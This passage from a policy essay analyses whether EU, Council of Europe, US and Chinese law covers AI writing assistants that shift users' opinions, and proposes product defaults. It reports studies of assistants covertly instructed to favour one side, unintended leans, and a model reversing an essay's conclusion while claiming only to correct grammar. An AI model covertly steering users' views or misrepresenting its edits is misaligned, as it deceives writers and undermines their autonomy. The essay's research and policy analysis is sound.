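According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal named only subliminal techniques and required an intention to modify behaviour. Lawmakers later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and systems that distort behaviour as an unintended effect.

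### Whether a changed attitude is changed behaviour

The autocomplete experiments measured attitudes with survey questions, but Article 5 is about behaviour and decisions. The European Commission's guidelines include "opinion- and belief-formation" in the decision-making that a technique can impair, but elsewhere they list opinion-formation and behaviour separately. The most natural reading is that a system can distort a decision by interfering with how someone forms an opinion, but that Article 5 applies only if a decision follows.

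On this reading, the AI Act would not cover a private change of mind about standardised testing. It would apply only if the person also made a decision, such as sending the school board a letter in favour of testing or voting for a candidate who supports it. This is almost the reverse of the right to freedom of thought, which is strictest about what happens before anyone acts.

The distortion must also be substantial. Regulators normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group concerned, and there is no fixed threshold for the percentage of users affected. Most users in the 2023 experiment answered as they would have without the assistant, so it is difficult to argue that the average user lost much of her ability to decide. But the Commission thinks an informed decision requires some understanding of how the AI system may affect one's behaviour, which most participants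 lacked.

Proof is easier than in a human rights claim. A regulator only has to show that the system is likely to distort decisions, not that it changed a particular person's mind, and may rely on scientific evidence. Group averages are the right kind of evidence here, though they are little help to an individual claimant.

### The requirement of significant harm

Most opinion-steering probably escapes the ban because it doesn't meet the fourth condition, which concerns harm. A new opinion on standardised testing, for example, is not one of the four types of harm the European Commission lists, which are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The Commission adds that broader harm to society may compound these in certain cases.

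A regulator could argue that a small shift among millions of users damages democratic debate, since the Commission accepts that scale is relevant. However, the Commission also writes that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant", so many slight effects do not add up to a significant one. The Commission treats short-term, reversible effects as less serious unless they occur frequently, and the shift from autocomplete may be short-lived.

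Whether the Article 5 ban applies can depend on what people are writing about. Suppose an assistant secretly favours a high-risk investment whenever people write about their pensions. Some users might move their savings and lose them, which is financial harm, so the ban would plausibly apply. If it secretly favoured one side on abortion, the politics would be more troubling, but Article 5 would probably not cover it.

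The Commission also gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It considers the chatbot lawful because any discomfort is temporary and outweighed by the long-term health benefits. Under an absolute right, a court that found the influence to be of a forbidden kind could not weigh the benefits in this way.

| Condition | Accidental lean | Secret instruction to favour one side |
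|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Probably not, if the lean is incidental | Probably manipulative, and deceptive if the provider advertises neutrality |
| Objective or effect | No objective, and little evidence of an effect | Yes, if the aim is to change what users decide |
| Distorted behaviour | Doubtful | Possible if users act differently, doubtful if only their attitudes change |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Unlikely on most public questions, possible where health, money or violence is involved |

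### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of these dates but not the one for the ban on manipulation. The table combines the amended text with the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

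| Rules | Apply from | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Duties on general-purpose models, Articles 53 and 55 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | No |
| Transparency, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Only for marking by systems already on the market, which had until 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, including those meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027 | Yes, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

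The amendments also make the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems built into very large platforms and, with some exceptions, of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would normally supervise a chatbot company's own writing assistant, while a national regulator would supervise an editor that a start-up builds on another company's model.

The AI Office can inspect documents, question staff, and order a company to give access to a system and explain it, so it could ask for a writing assistant's hidden instructions. These powers could make it easier to prove that someone told the assistant to favor a particular view. The Office also has to publish its decisions on breaches.

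Testing for political leans remains optional for most AI systems. A new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers process sensitive personal data under strict conditions to detect biases that could harm fundamental rights. EU data protection law counts political opinions as sensitive data, so a provider could in principle use them to test for a political lean. But the article expressly creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

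### The argument that EU law leaves a gap

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who simulated how a small editing bias spreads through a social network, conclude that EU law has a "severe accountability gap". They consider it problematic but still legal to introduce biases into what users write and read. They base this mainly on four sets of rules and do not discuss Article 5 of the AI Act. They also describe the Act as not yet in force, although its ban on manipulation and its duties on general-purpose models already applied at the time.

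Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, and to tell companies that build on the models about their capabilities and limitations. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether this includes testing for, or disclosing, a model's lean toward particular opinions. That seems right, because Article 53 does not mention such a lean.

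Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a biased edit would qualify, because the Act's examples of systemic risk include illegal, false and discriminatory content. They may be too pessimistic, since the Act's definition also covers reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. The systemic risks in the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models include harmful manipulation, which covers the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour. The code addresses changed attitudes more clearly than Article 5 does, but it is voluntary, and "strategic" suggests a deliberate campaign more than an unintended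 effect of training.

The high-risk category covers systems intended to sway elections, referendums or the way people vote. From December 2027, their providers will have to manage risks, test for bias and make human oversight possible. As Tsirtsis and colleagues point out, ordinary assistants do not have this purpose. An assistant built with a hidden political aim might also fall outside the category, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A party that openly offered supporters a tool for writing persuasive letters to voters could therefore face more duties than a company that hid the same aim.

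Article 50 requires providers to mark generated text in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Neither duty includes disclosing which side the AI favoured, so a user who sees such a label learns only that AI helped to write the text.

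SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* lists spelling and grammar correction among the exceptions for editing. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes the exception as covering standard editing that does not change substance or meaning. On this description, the provider could not rely on the exception when Claude Haiku corrected a student's grammar and reversed her essay's conclusion. But a machine-readable mark would not have shown the student how her argument had changed. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of these guidelines in July 2026 and said they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

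Two other EU laws narrow the gap for deliberate steering. Consumer law bans misleading commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm. If a company sells subscriptions to a "neutral" assistant that it has told to favour one side, a regulator could treat the false claim as misleading even if no user's opinion changes. The EU's regulation on political advertising requires disclosure and restricts the use of personal data to target voters. It could apply if a party paid a provider to have an assistant promote its message, but probably not if the provider acted on its own convictions.

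Tsirtsis and colleagues are therefore largely right that there is a legal gap for assistants that lean toward a view by accident, because no provision clearly requires a test, a warning or a correction. They overstate the gap for secret steering. Several laws could apply to it in particular circumstances, though none contains a general rule against it.

### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

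The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, which store what users post and make it available to the public. The editing button that LinkedIn used to offer was part of such a platform. Word processors and email programs normally are not online platforms, so the Act does not cover many of the places where people write with AI.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues are unsure whether a judge would count biased AI edits among these risks. They want more research on whether such edits affect civic discourse or voting. In their view, biased text also differs from disinformation because it need not be false or misleading.

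Nobody has measured an effect on a whole population, but Article 34 also covers "foreseeable" effects, so a platform cannot wait for proof of damage before it considers the risk. The article also lists effects on civic discourse and elections without requiring that the content be false. According to the European Commission, the assessment should include any relevant algorithmic system, as well as recommendations and advertising. That seems to include an editing tool that shifts many posts in one direction. A platform would still have some freedom in how it reduces the risk, and the law does not require political balance.

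Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies to all but the smallest companies' platforms and does not require significant harm. Tsirtsis and colleagues do not discuss it. Lawmakers wrote it mainly for "dark patterns", such as a cancel button that is hard to find, and a court might decide that a model's choice of words is not part of an interface. The case for applying Article 25 is stronger when a label misdescribes what a feature does. For example, a button labelled "improve" arguably misleads users if it regularly reverses the meaning of their posts.

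The Commission enforced this rule in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly because it found that the platform's blue checkmarks misled users about whether accounts were verified. Because that case concerned a label, it gives little indication of how the Commission would treat opinions in generated text. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that enforcement will be effective, since large technology companies oppose the EU's rules and have withdrawn from voluntary commitments on disinformation.

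### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. Unlike the Council's 2019 declaration on algorithmic manipulation, it binds the states that ratify it once it is in force. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Article 5 requires states to take measures that seek to protect democratic processes, including people's "ability to freely form opinions". This addresses AI's influence on opinions more directly than anything in the AI Act.

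This wording covers opinions directly and does not require a banned technique, a distorted decision or significant harm. It is also weak, because a state only has to adopt measures that "seek to" protect this ability, and can choose those measures. A state may either apply the convention's obligations to private companies or address the risks by other means. Users cannot take a complaint to an international court under the convention, though a government that ignored AI steering altogether would struggle to explain how it complied.

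### National rules and free speech

The United States has no general federal ban on AI that steers opinions. A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" comes close to one, but only for federal purchasing. It told agencies to buy only language models whose developers do not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Like the tests for manipulation, the order distinguishes secret steering from a lean that is open or requested. It does not cover accidental leans or the assistants that the public uses, and officials could apply it selectively because they must decide which judgments are ideological.

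State laws are narrower. California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or a sale. An assistant that everyone knows is software does not breach it. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 has a section on manipulating human behaviour, but that section applies only to AI that someone intentionally designs or uses to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime.

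A broader ban would face an obstacle in the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech from government restriction. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court explained that a state may not restrict private speech to produce what it considers a better balance of views. A law requiring assistants to be politically neutral would have that purpose. However, the decision concerned how platforms select other people's posts, and courts have not settled whether a language model's output is protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was.

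If a court does look for a speaker behind the text, it may protect a deliberate lean more than an accidental one. A company that tells its assistant to oppose the death penalty is expressing a view, as a newspaper does in an editorial, whereas an accidental lean expresses no one's view. Most tests for manipulation, however, treat the deliberate lean as worse. The two approaches are easiest to reconcile if a law targets the concealment rather than the opinion. American courts accept some compulsory disclosures of plain facts about a product, so a duty to reveal an instruction to favour one side would be more likely to be upheld than a ban on giving one. A duty to admit to "bias" would be riskier, since people disagree about what is biased.

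Companies in the EU also have freedom of expression, but lawmakers can restrict it when doing so is necessary and proportionate. In its 2026 amendments, the EU banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, and defended the ban as closely tailored because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people. A ban on assistants that favor one side of an issue would be much harder to tailor, because a regulator would first have to decide what counts as a neutral answer on abortion or immigration.

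Governments can also use such rules to impose their own views. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Providers there have to build in a bias chosen by the state, and users who switch to another approved assistant will get one that is subject to the same requirement.

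## Default settings for writing assistants

A default is the setting that applies when the user changes nothing. In a writing assistant, the defaults determine whether a suggestion appears before the writer has decided what she thinks, how long it is and whether it argues for a position. Users can usually change these settings, but someone who has not noticed that the suggestions favor one side has no reason to look for them.

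Suppose a million people have an assistant like the one in the 2023 autocomplete experiment. If suggestions were on for everyone, about 100,000 more people would agree with the view it promotes. If suggestions were off by default and one user in five switched them on (an invented share), the increase would be about 20,000, assuming those users were as easy to influence as the rest.

According to *Reactive Writers*, AI suggestions now enter people's writing most often at the cursor, in email programs and word processors. This is also the kind of AI writing help with the best evidence of changed attitudes.

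### When the help arrives

The simplest change is to show suggestions only when the user asks for them, for example by pressing a key. Writers could then finish planning a sentence before seeing a suggestion.

The evidence for this default is indirect. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* felt that the writing was theirs partly because they could choose when to ask for suggestions. But users of the biased assistants also felt in control, so that feeling is a poor measure of influence. No published experiment seems to have given two groups the same biased model, with automatic suggestions for one group and suggestions at the press of a key for the other, and compared their attitudes afterwards. Such an experiment would not be hard to run, since the platform behind *Reactive Writers* is open source. With this default, most users would just press a key when they wanted a suggestion. People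 who type with difficulty may want constant suggestions, but they would only have to switch them on once.

A stricter default would offer help only after the writer has produced a draft. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports that when the AI received a writer's reasons as bullet points, it changed readers' impressions of her by an average of 10.2 points out of 100, almost as much as when it received only a number for her opinion. The change was smaller when she wrote her reasons out as a full paragraph, though a model that starts from a full paragraph also has less to make up. These figures describe readers' impressions, not the writer's own attitude.

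LinkedIn once had a weak version of this rule. The drafting tool it introduced in 2023 required users to enter at least 30 words about what they wanted to say, according to Analytics Drift's *LinkedIn Unveils AI-powered Post Generation Feature to Save Time*. Thirty words are closer to a few bullet points than to the paragraphs of 100 words or more in the experiment, so the requirement may not have preserved much of the writer's meaning.

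Writing first might also protect a writer's attitude by committing her to a position. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking for opinions before the task for this reason. However, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked weeks in advance, and attitudes still shifted. A draft written five minutes ago may commit a person more than a survey answer given last month, but that is a guess. This default would also deny help to people who cannot get started, when they most need it, so a provider would have to let them skip the draft.

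Shorter completions leave less room for an argument. If assistants suggested only a few words, as older tools did, users would lose little time, since even whole-sentence suggestions save them little. The greater loss would be the ideas that longer suggestions offer. Short suggestions can still do harm. Earlier research found that slanted predictive text changed the tone of people's reviews, and a single added word can turn "The death penalty is" into an opinion. Nobody has compared how long and short suggestions affect attitudes.

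No law requires any of these three defaults, and soft law, such as Shaheed's UN report, supports them only in general terms.

### Unrequested arguments and several viewpoints

An assistant could still complete names, dates and routine phrases but offer reasons on contested questions only when the user asks. This would address the main problem in the autocomplete experiments, where people received arguments they had not asked for. The evidence is again indirect, because researchers have shown the effects of displaying such arguments but have not tested a product that leaves them out.

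OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, similarly prohibits the assistant from steering the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own, which can include "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". This rule is easier to follow in a conversation than when completing a user's sentence. If a user types "I oppose the death penalty because", any useful completion is an argument. A provider could treat the unfinished sentence as a request for one, or wait to suggest anything until the user presses a key. It would also need software to recognise contested questions, and that software would make mistakes. For example, it would probably recognise abortion but might miss a local dispute over a bus lane.

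When a user asks for ideas, the assistant could show several viewpoints together. Otherwise, a writer who accepts every argument she finds true could end up with a one-sided essay. The closest experiment, by Huq and colleagues, found an effect on whom participants talked to, but few of them changed their stance.

An assistant that shows opposing views side by side still has to put one first. According to an article from Bocconi University, assistants steer people by choosing what to show them and in what order, so a provider should at least vary which side comes first. Showing both sides also takes longer to read, and it will annoy someone who already knows what she wants to argue. It works better in a side panel than in the middle of a sentence. On a settled factual question, it can make a weak position look stronger than it is.

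### Rewriting without changing the position

When an assistant rewrites text, the natural default is to mark every change and check that the text still takes the same position. Röttger and colleagues ran the most direct test of such a check, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. Each writer listed reasons for their opinion, and a model turned those reasons into a paragraph. Without a safeguard, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than the paragraphs they wrote themselves.

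The researchers first tried a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's stance. The distortion was then 6.2 points, and chance could explain the difference from the distortion without the instruction (p = 0.08). The instruction may have helped slightly, but a provider that relies on one like it has little reason to think the problem is solved.

They then tried a method called reranking, which works in three steps:

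1. One scoring model, trained on readers' ratings, predicts from the writer's bullet points how strong her own paragraph would seem.
2. The writing assistant produces several versions of the paragraph, and another scoring model predicts how strong each would seem.
3. The software shows the writer the version with the smallest predicted difference.

Reranking reduced the distortion by 54.6%, to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking. Writers objected to seeming extreme but liked seeming confident and clear, and readers' impressions of these qualities tended to rise and fall together. Reducing the extremity also shrank the gain in apparent confidence by 27.3% and the gain in clarity by 26.9%. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to build less distorting assistants unless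 someone resolves this trade-off.

Instead of reranking in the background, an assistant could compare the text before and after an edit and warn the writer if its position has moved, but false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose that 2% of edits reverse a writer's stance, and that the check catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of faithful edits. These figures are invented, though the best scorer that Tsirtsis and colleagues built misclassified 10–13% of human-written texts. Out of 1,000 edits, the check would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 98. Only about one warning in six would be right, and users would soon learn to click past them. A real check might do better, because a scorer may misclassify the original and the edited version in the same way, and the errors would cancel out.

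Marking the changes costs the provider almost nothing, but researchers have not tested whether it helps people notice a changed position. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' main study seldom edited the AI's paragraphs, so people may pay no more attention to a page with thirty coloured corrections than to one with none. Highlighting a single sentence and asking "Is this still what you mean?" might get more attention.

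EU law does not require either safeguard, but its rules on misleading interfaces and advertising might apply if a company promised that edits would keep the user's meaning and the tool regularly changed it.

### LinkedIn's switch to a proofreader

LinkedIn has made the clearest change to a default so far. On 30 July 2026, the company announced that it was removing its "enhance your post" tool (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). According to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, LinkedIn is also removing the tool for messages. Chief product officer Hari Srinivasan says the replacement "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice".

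In a post quoted in *LinkedIn is Cracking Down on ‘AI Slop’ with New Reporting Tool* (Constantz, 2026), Srinivasan explained this by saying that people come to LinkedIn for real people and "their real perspectives, ideas and expertise". LinkedIn did not present it as a way to protect anyone's opinions. The same announcement introduced a button for reporting posts that seem to be "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine text. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an analysis by the detection company Pangram, whose tool flagged 40% of long posts and 30% of short ones on LinkedIn as fully AI-generated. Srinivasan also said that using AI is not always bad and that many people refine their thoughts with it.

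The old tool had been prominent but not especially popular. ITPro's *LinkedIn's AI positivity is taking us in the wrong direction*, an opinion piece, complained that LinkedIn immediately offered AI help to anyone who went to write a post. Ryan Roslansky, then LinkedIn's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the tool was "not as popular as I thought it would be", as Entrepreneur reports. He thought users feared that others would call them out for posting AI text. LinkedIn may therefore have given up little by removing the tool, and the decision would be harder for a company whose rewriting tool is popular.

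A proofreader has fewer opportunities to change what a post means, so the new default is probably safer. But a tool can keep someone's informal tone and still change their position, for example by dropping the word "not". Abdulhai and colleagues found that a model could reverse an essay's conclusion when asked only to correct its grammar. LinkedIn could measure how often this happens by scoring posts before and after proofreading, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with other models.

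### Provider rules and hidden instructions

AI providers' published rules for model behaviour are voluntary, but they show what providers consider a proper default. OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". Its models should present moral and political questions without taking a stance by default, but argue for one side when a user asks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some defaults, such as tone, can change with the context, but only an explicit instruction can override objectivity. The company argues that requiring an instruction keeps a change of viewpoint transparent.

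A person using a writing assistant may not know that it has been instructed to take a side. The instruction can come from a developer, a business that builds its own product on OpenAI's model. In an example in the *Model Spec*, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant does so when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the user "may not be aware" of the instruction and says it generally gives developers broad latitude, although some intentional deception breaches its usage policies. Under the same rules, the model should keep the text of a developer's instructions private by default, so a suspicious user could ask the assistant what it had been told and get a refusal.

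A stricter rule, which developers cannot override, forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. It does not help much here, because an assistant that favours the same side for every user is not targeting any particular person or group.

OpenAI sets a stricter rule for its own products. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, it commits never to use its hidden system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in ChatGPT and similar services. This rules out secret steering of the kind tested in the autocomplete experiments, but not unintentional bias. The commitment also doesn't cover people who use another company's editor built on the same model.

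OpenAI points out that the rules describe the model, not the whole product. They do not determine whether an email program shows a suggestion after two seconds or waits for a key press. OpenAI also admits that its released models do not yet fully follow the rules.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* contains a similar admission about Claude and promises openness about the differences, for example in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany welcomes the document's release but identifies a possible conflict between the loyalty it expects Claude to show Anthropic and Claude's commitment to helping people trust what they read. Shany asks how that loyalty would affect Claude's answers to researchers examining the company critically. The same question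 applies to someone using Claude to draft a complaint about Anthropic.

A better default would be for providers and developers to disclose any instruction that affects viewpoints. The rest of their instructions, including trade secrets and safety rules, could stay private. Disclosure is unlikely to protect many users directly, since warnings about bias did not reliably reduce the shift in opinions in the 2026 autocomplete experiment. Röttger and colleagues tested warnings about distorted text on 669 writers, who had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. One pop-up told them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The pop-ups did not reliably change how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it to their own.

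Disclosure is more useful to outsiders, as the audit of X's published instructions for "Explain this post" showed. Soft law also supports disclosure, since Shaheed lists concealment as one of four factors for identifying manipulation. Binding law mostly applies to false claims, such as advertising an assistant as neutral when it has secret instructions.

### Testing for a lean before release

A provider could measure how its assistant treats contested questions before releasing it. To test drafting, it would send the assistant many requests that take no side and measure the share of drafts that argue in favour. If every draft takes one side or the other, about 1,070 drafts on a topic are enough to estimate that share to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. To test rewriting, it would score the stance of human-written texts before and after the assistant edits them. Asking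 the model for its views is not enough, because its answers are a poor guide to how it edits.

The test should cover the finished product, including its hidden instructions, and the provider should repeat it after each update. Tech Policy Press' *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* warns that checking private conversations with personalised assistants for a diversity of views would create massive privacy problems for regulators. Testing with made-up requests avoids these problems, though it can miss biases that appear only after an assistant has learned about its user.

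OpenAI already publishes some tests of its models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* came with a set of scenarios that measure how well models follow the rules, and newer models scored better. The company attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by more recent rules. It also published a test of political bias in October 2025. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* criticises that test because OpenAI never defined "bias". The test instead measured behaviours such as expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side. Those are reasonable things to measure, but an assistant could avoid all of these behaviours and still turn a sceptical post into a supportive one.

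Audits have almost no downside for users unless they delay a release or lead the provider to remove useful features. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights recommend that companies look for harm to human rights, but neither they nor EU law clearly requires companies to test whether a writing assistant favors particular opinions.

| Default | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Cost to users | Legal status |
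|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions off until requested | Interrupted thinking | Indirect | A key press | Voluntary |
| Help only after a draft | The model supplies the position | Full drafts reduced distortion, bullet points hardly did; no test on attitudes | No help with getting started | Voluntary |
| Shorter completions | Suggestions that contain whole arguments | Indirect; slanted short suggestions can still change text | Fewer ideas, slightly slower writing | Voluntary |
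| No unrequested argument on contested questions | Steering that the user did not ask for | Indirect | Gaps and errors in what counts as contested | Voluntary; close to OpenAI's own rules |
| Several viewpoints side by side | One-sided selection | Indirect | More reading, possible false balance | Voluntary |
| Marked changes and a stance check | Edits that alter the writer's position | Reranking cut distortion by 54.6%; marked changes untested | Plainer text, false alarms | Voluntary; misleading labels may be unlawful |
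| Disclosure of instructions on viewpoints | Secret steering | Helps researchers find causes; warnings rarely help users | Little | Soft law favours it; EU law bans false claims of neutrality |
| Stance audits before release | Accidental and hidden leans | Audits have found leans; no evidence yet that they protect users | Little, perhaps slower releases | Soft law recommends checks for harm; no clear duty to test for leans |

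### One post under two sets of defaults

Suppose a woman wants to write about a proposal to abolish the death penalty in her state. She thinks the courts have probably sent innocent people to their deaths. But someone murdered a friend's brother, and she does not know how she would vote. She types "help me with a post about the death penalty" into her assistant.

Under the first set of defaults, the assistant writes a full post at once. Her request didn't state a position, so the model supplies one, opposing the death penalty because of wrongful convictions. She agrees with that argument and keeps it. She adds two sentences about her friend's family, ending with "I honestly don't know how I'd vote", and presses "improve". The model changes the ending to "It's a painful subject, but we can do better." She thinks the change is only stylistic and publishes a post against the death penalty.

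Under the second set, the same request brings up an empty box and a question about what she thinks so far, with a button to skip it. She writes four sentences, including the one about not knowing how she would vote. The assistant offers to correct her language, list arguments she has not mentioned, or argue for a side of her choice. She asks for the list and gets two arguments for each side, in random order. One of them, that a life sentence without parole also protects the public, is new to her, and she adds it. She then has the assistant correct her language. It shows the changes in colour and notes beside the last sentence that the correction has made her sound more certain, so she restores her own words.

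The second post takes longer to write and reads less smoothly. She may still come to oppose the death penalty, and the list could have led her to that view if the model chose stronger arguments for that side. The defaults did not stop the AI from influencing her, but she had stated her doubt before the model offered a conclusion, and she saw when an edit removed that doubt.

### No agreed neutral point

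In the example, checking the edit was easier than choosing the four arguments. A model's rewrite can be compared with the writer's own position, which it should ideally leave unchanged, but when a model supplies arguments, someone has to decide what a fair selection would be.

The simplest default is to give opposing views equal space. Another is to follow public opinion. If 60% of people in one country support the death penalty and 30% in a neighbouring country do (invented figures), a list of ten arguments would contain six in favour in the first country and three in the second. A third default is to follow the evidence. That makes sense when the question is whether executions deter murder, but no study can settle whether a state may ever kill.

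OpenAI combines these ideas in its rules. Its models should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. These two standards can conflict when a popular claim has weak evidence. The rules also make an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which the model should call wrong. It is hard to decide whether this exception covers the death penalty. Most European states have renounced it in a human rights treaty, while the United States and many other countries keep it, so a model favours one side whether it treats the death penalty as an open question or as a violation.

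*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, which discusses the first version of the rules, suggests that a model should separate factual claims from value judgements instead of just presenting "both sides". This would help the woman in the example see which of the four arguments she could check. It would not determine which facts the assistant should select, and *Reactive Writers* points out that any assistant has to choose some framings, examples and arguments over others.

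Providers could try to avoid the problem by matching suggestions to each user's views. Users might like this, since *Reactive Writers* cites research suggesting that suggestions in a person's own voice can increase their sense of control. But they would then see mainly arguments they already accept. Liu and colleagues also found that models tend to overstate mild positions, so a matched assistant could make a hesitant supporter write like a firm one. The assistant would also first have to infer users' politics, which many would rather keep private. Tech Policy Press expects neither companies nor governments to fix over-agreeable assistants and leaves it to users to demand more varied information, which is hard for people who mostly do not notice when suggestions favor one side.

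### Withheld help and official neutrality

A cautious provider might switch off all help with political writing. This would protect some users from an assistant's political slant, but people who struggle to write without help, such as a person with dyslexia or someone writing to a council in her third language, may not send the letter at all. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers seem better educated and more likely to be native speakers, and they note that earlier research saw such effects as a possible gain for equality. Unequal access to AI could instead increase inequality.

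OpenAI treats a refusal to discuss a controversial topic as "itself a form of agenda", because it favours the status quo. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents this as a matter of intellectual freedom. This is a good argument against refusing requests but a weaker one against waiting for them, because an assistant that offers no opinion on the death penalty until someone asks has not kept anyone from writing about it.

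If a government required assistants to be neutral, officials would have to decide which questions are open and what a balanced answer contains. Every approved assistant would then follow the same official view of balance, which could influence more people than one company's slant.

Rules about procedure carry less risk. A regulator can require suggestions to wait for a key press, or edits to appear in colour, without taking a position on the death penalty. The risk returns if the rule covers only "political" writing, since someone must then decide which subjects are political. A rule that covers all writing, from cake recipes to letters about a referendum, would inconvenience more people, but officials would not have to make that decision.
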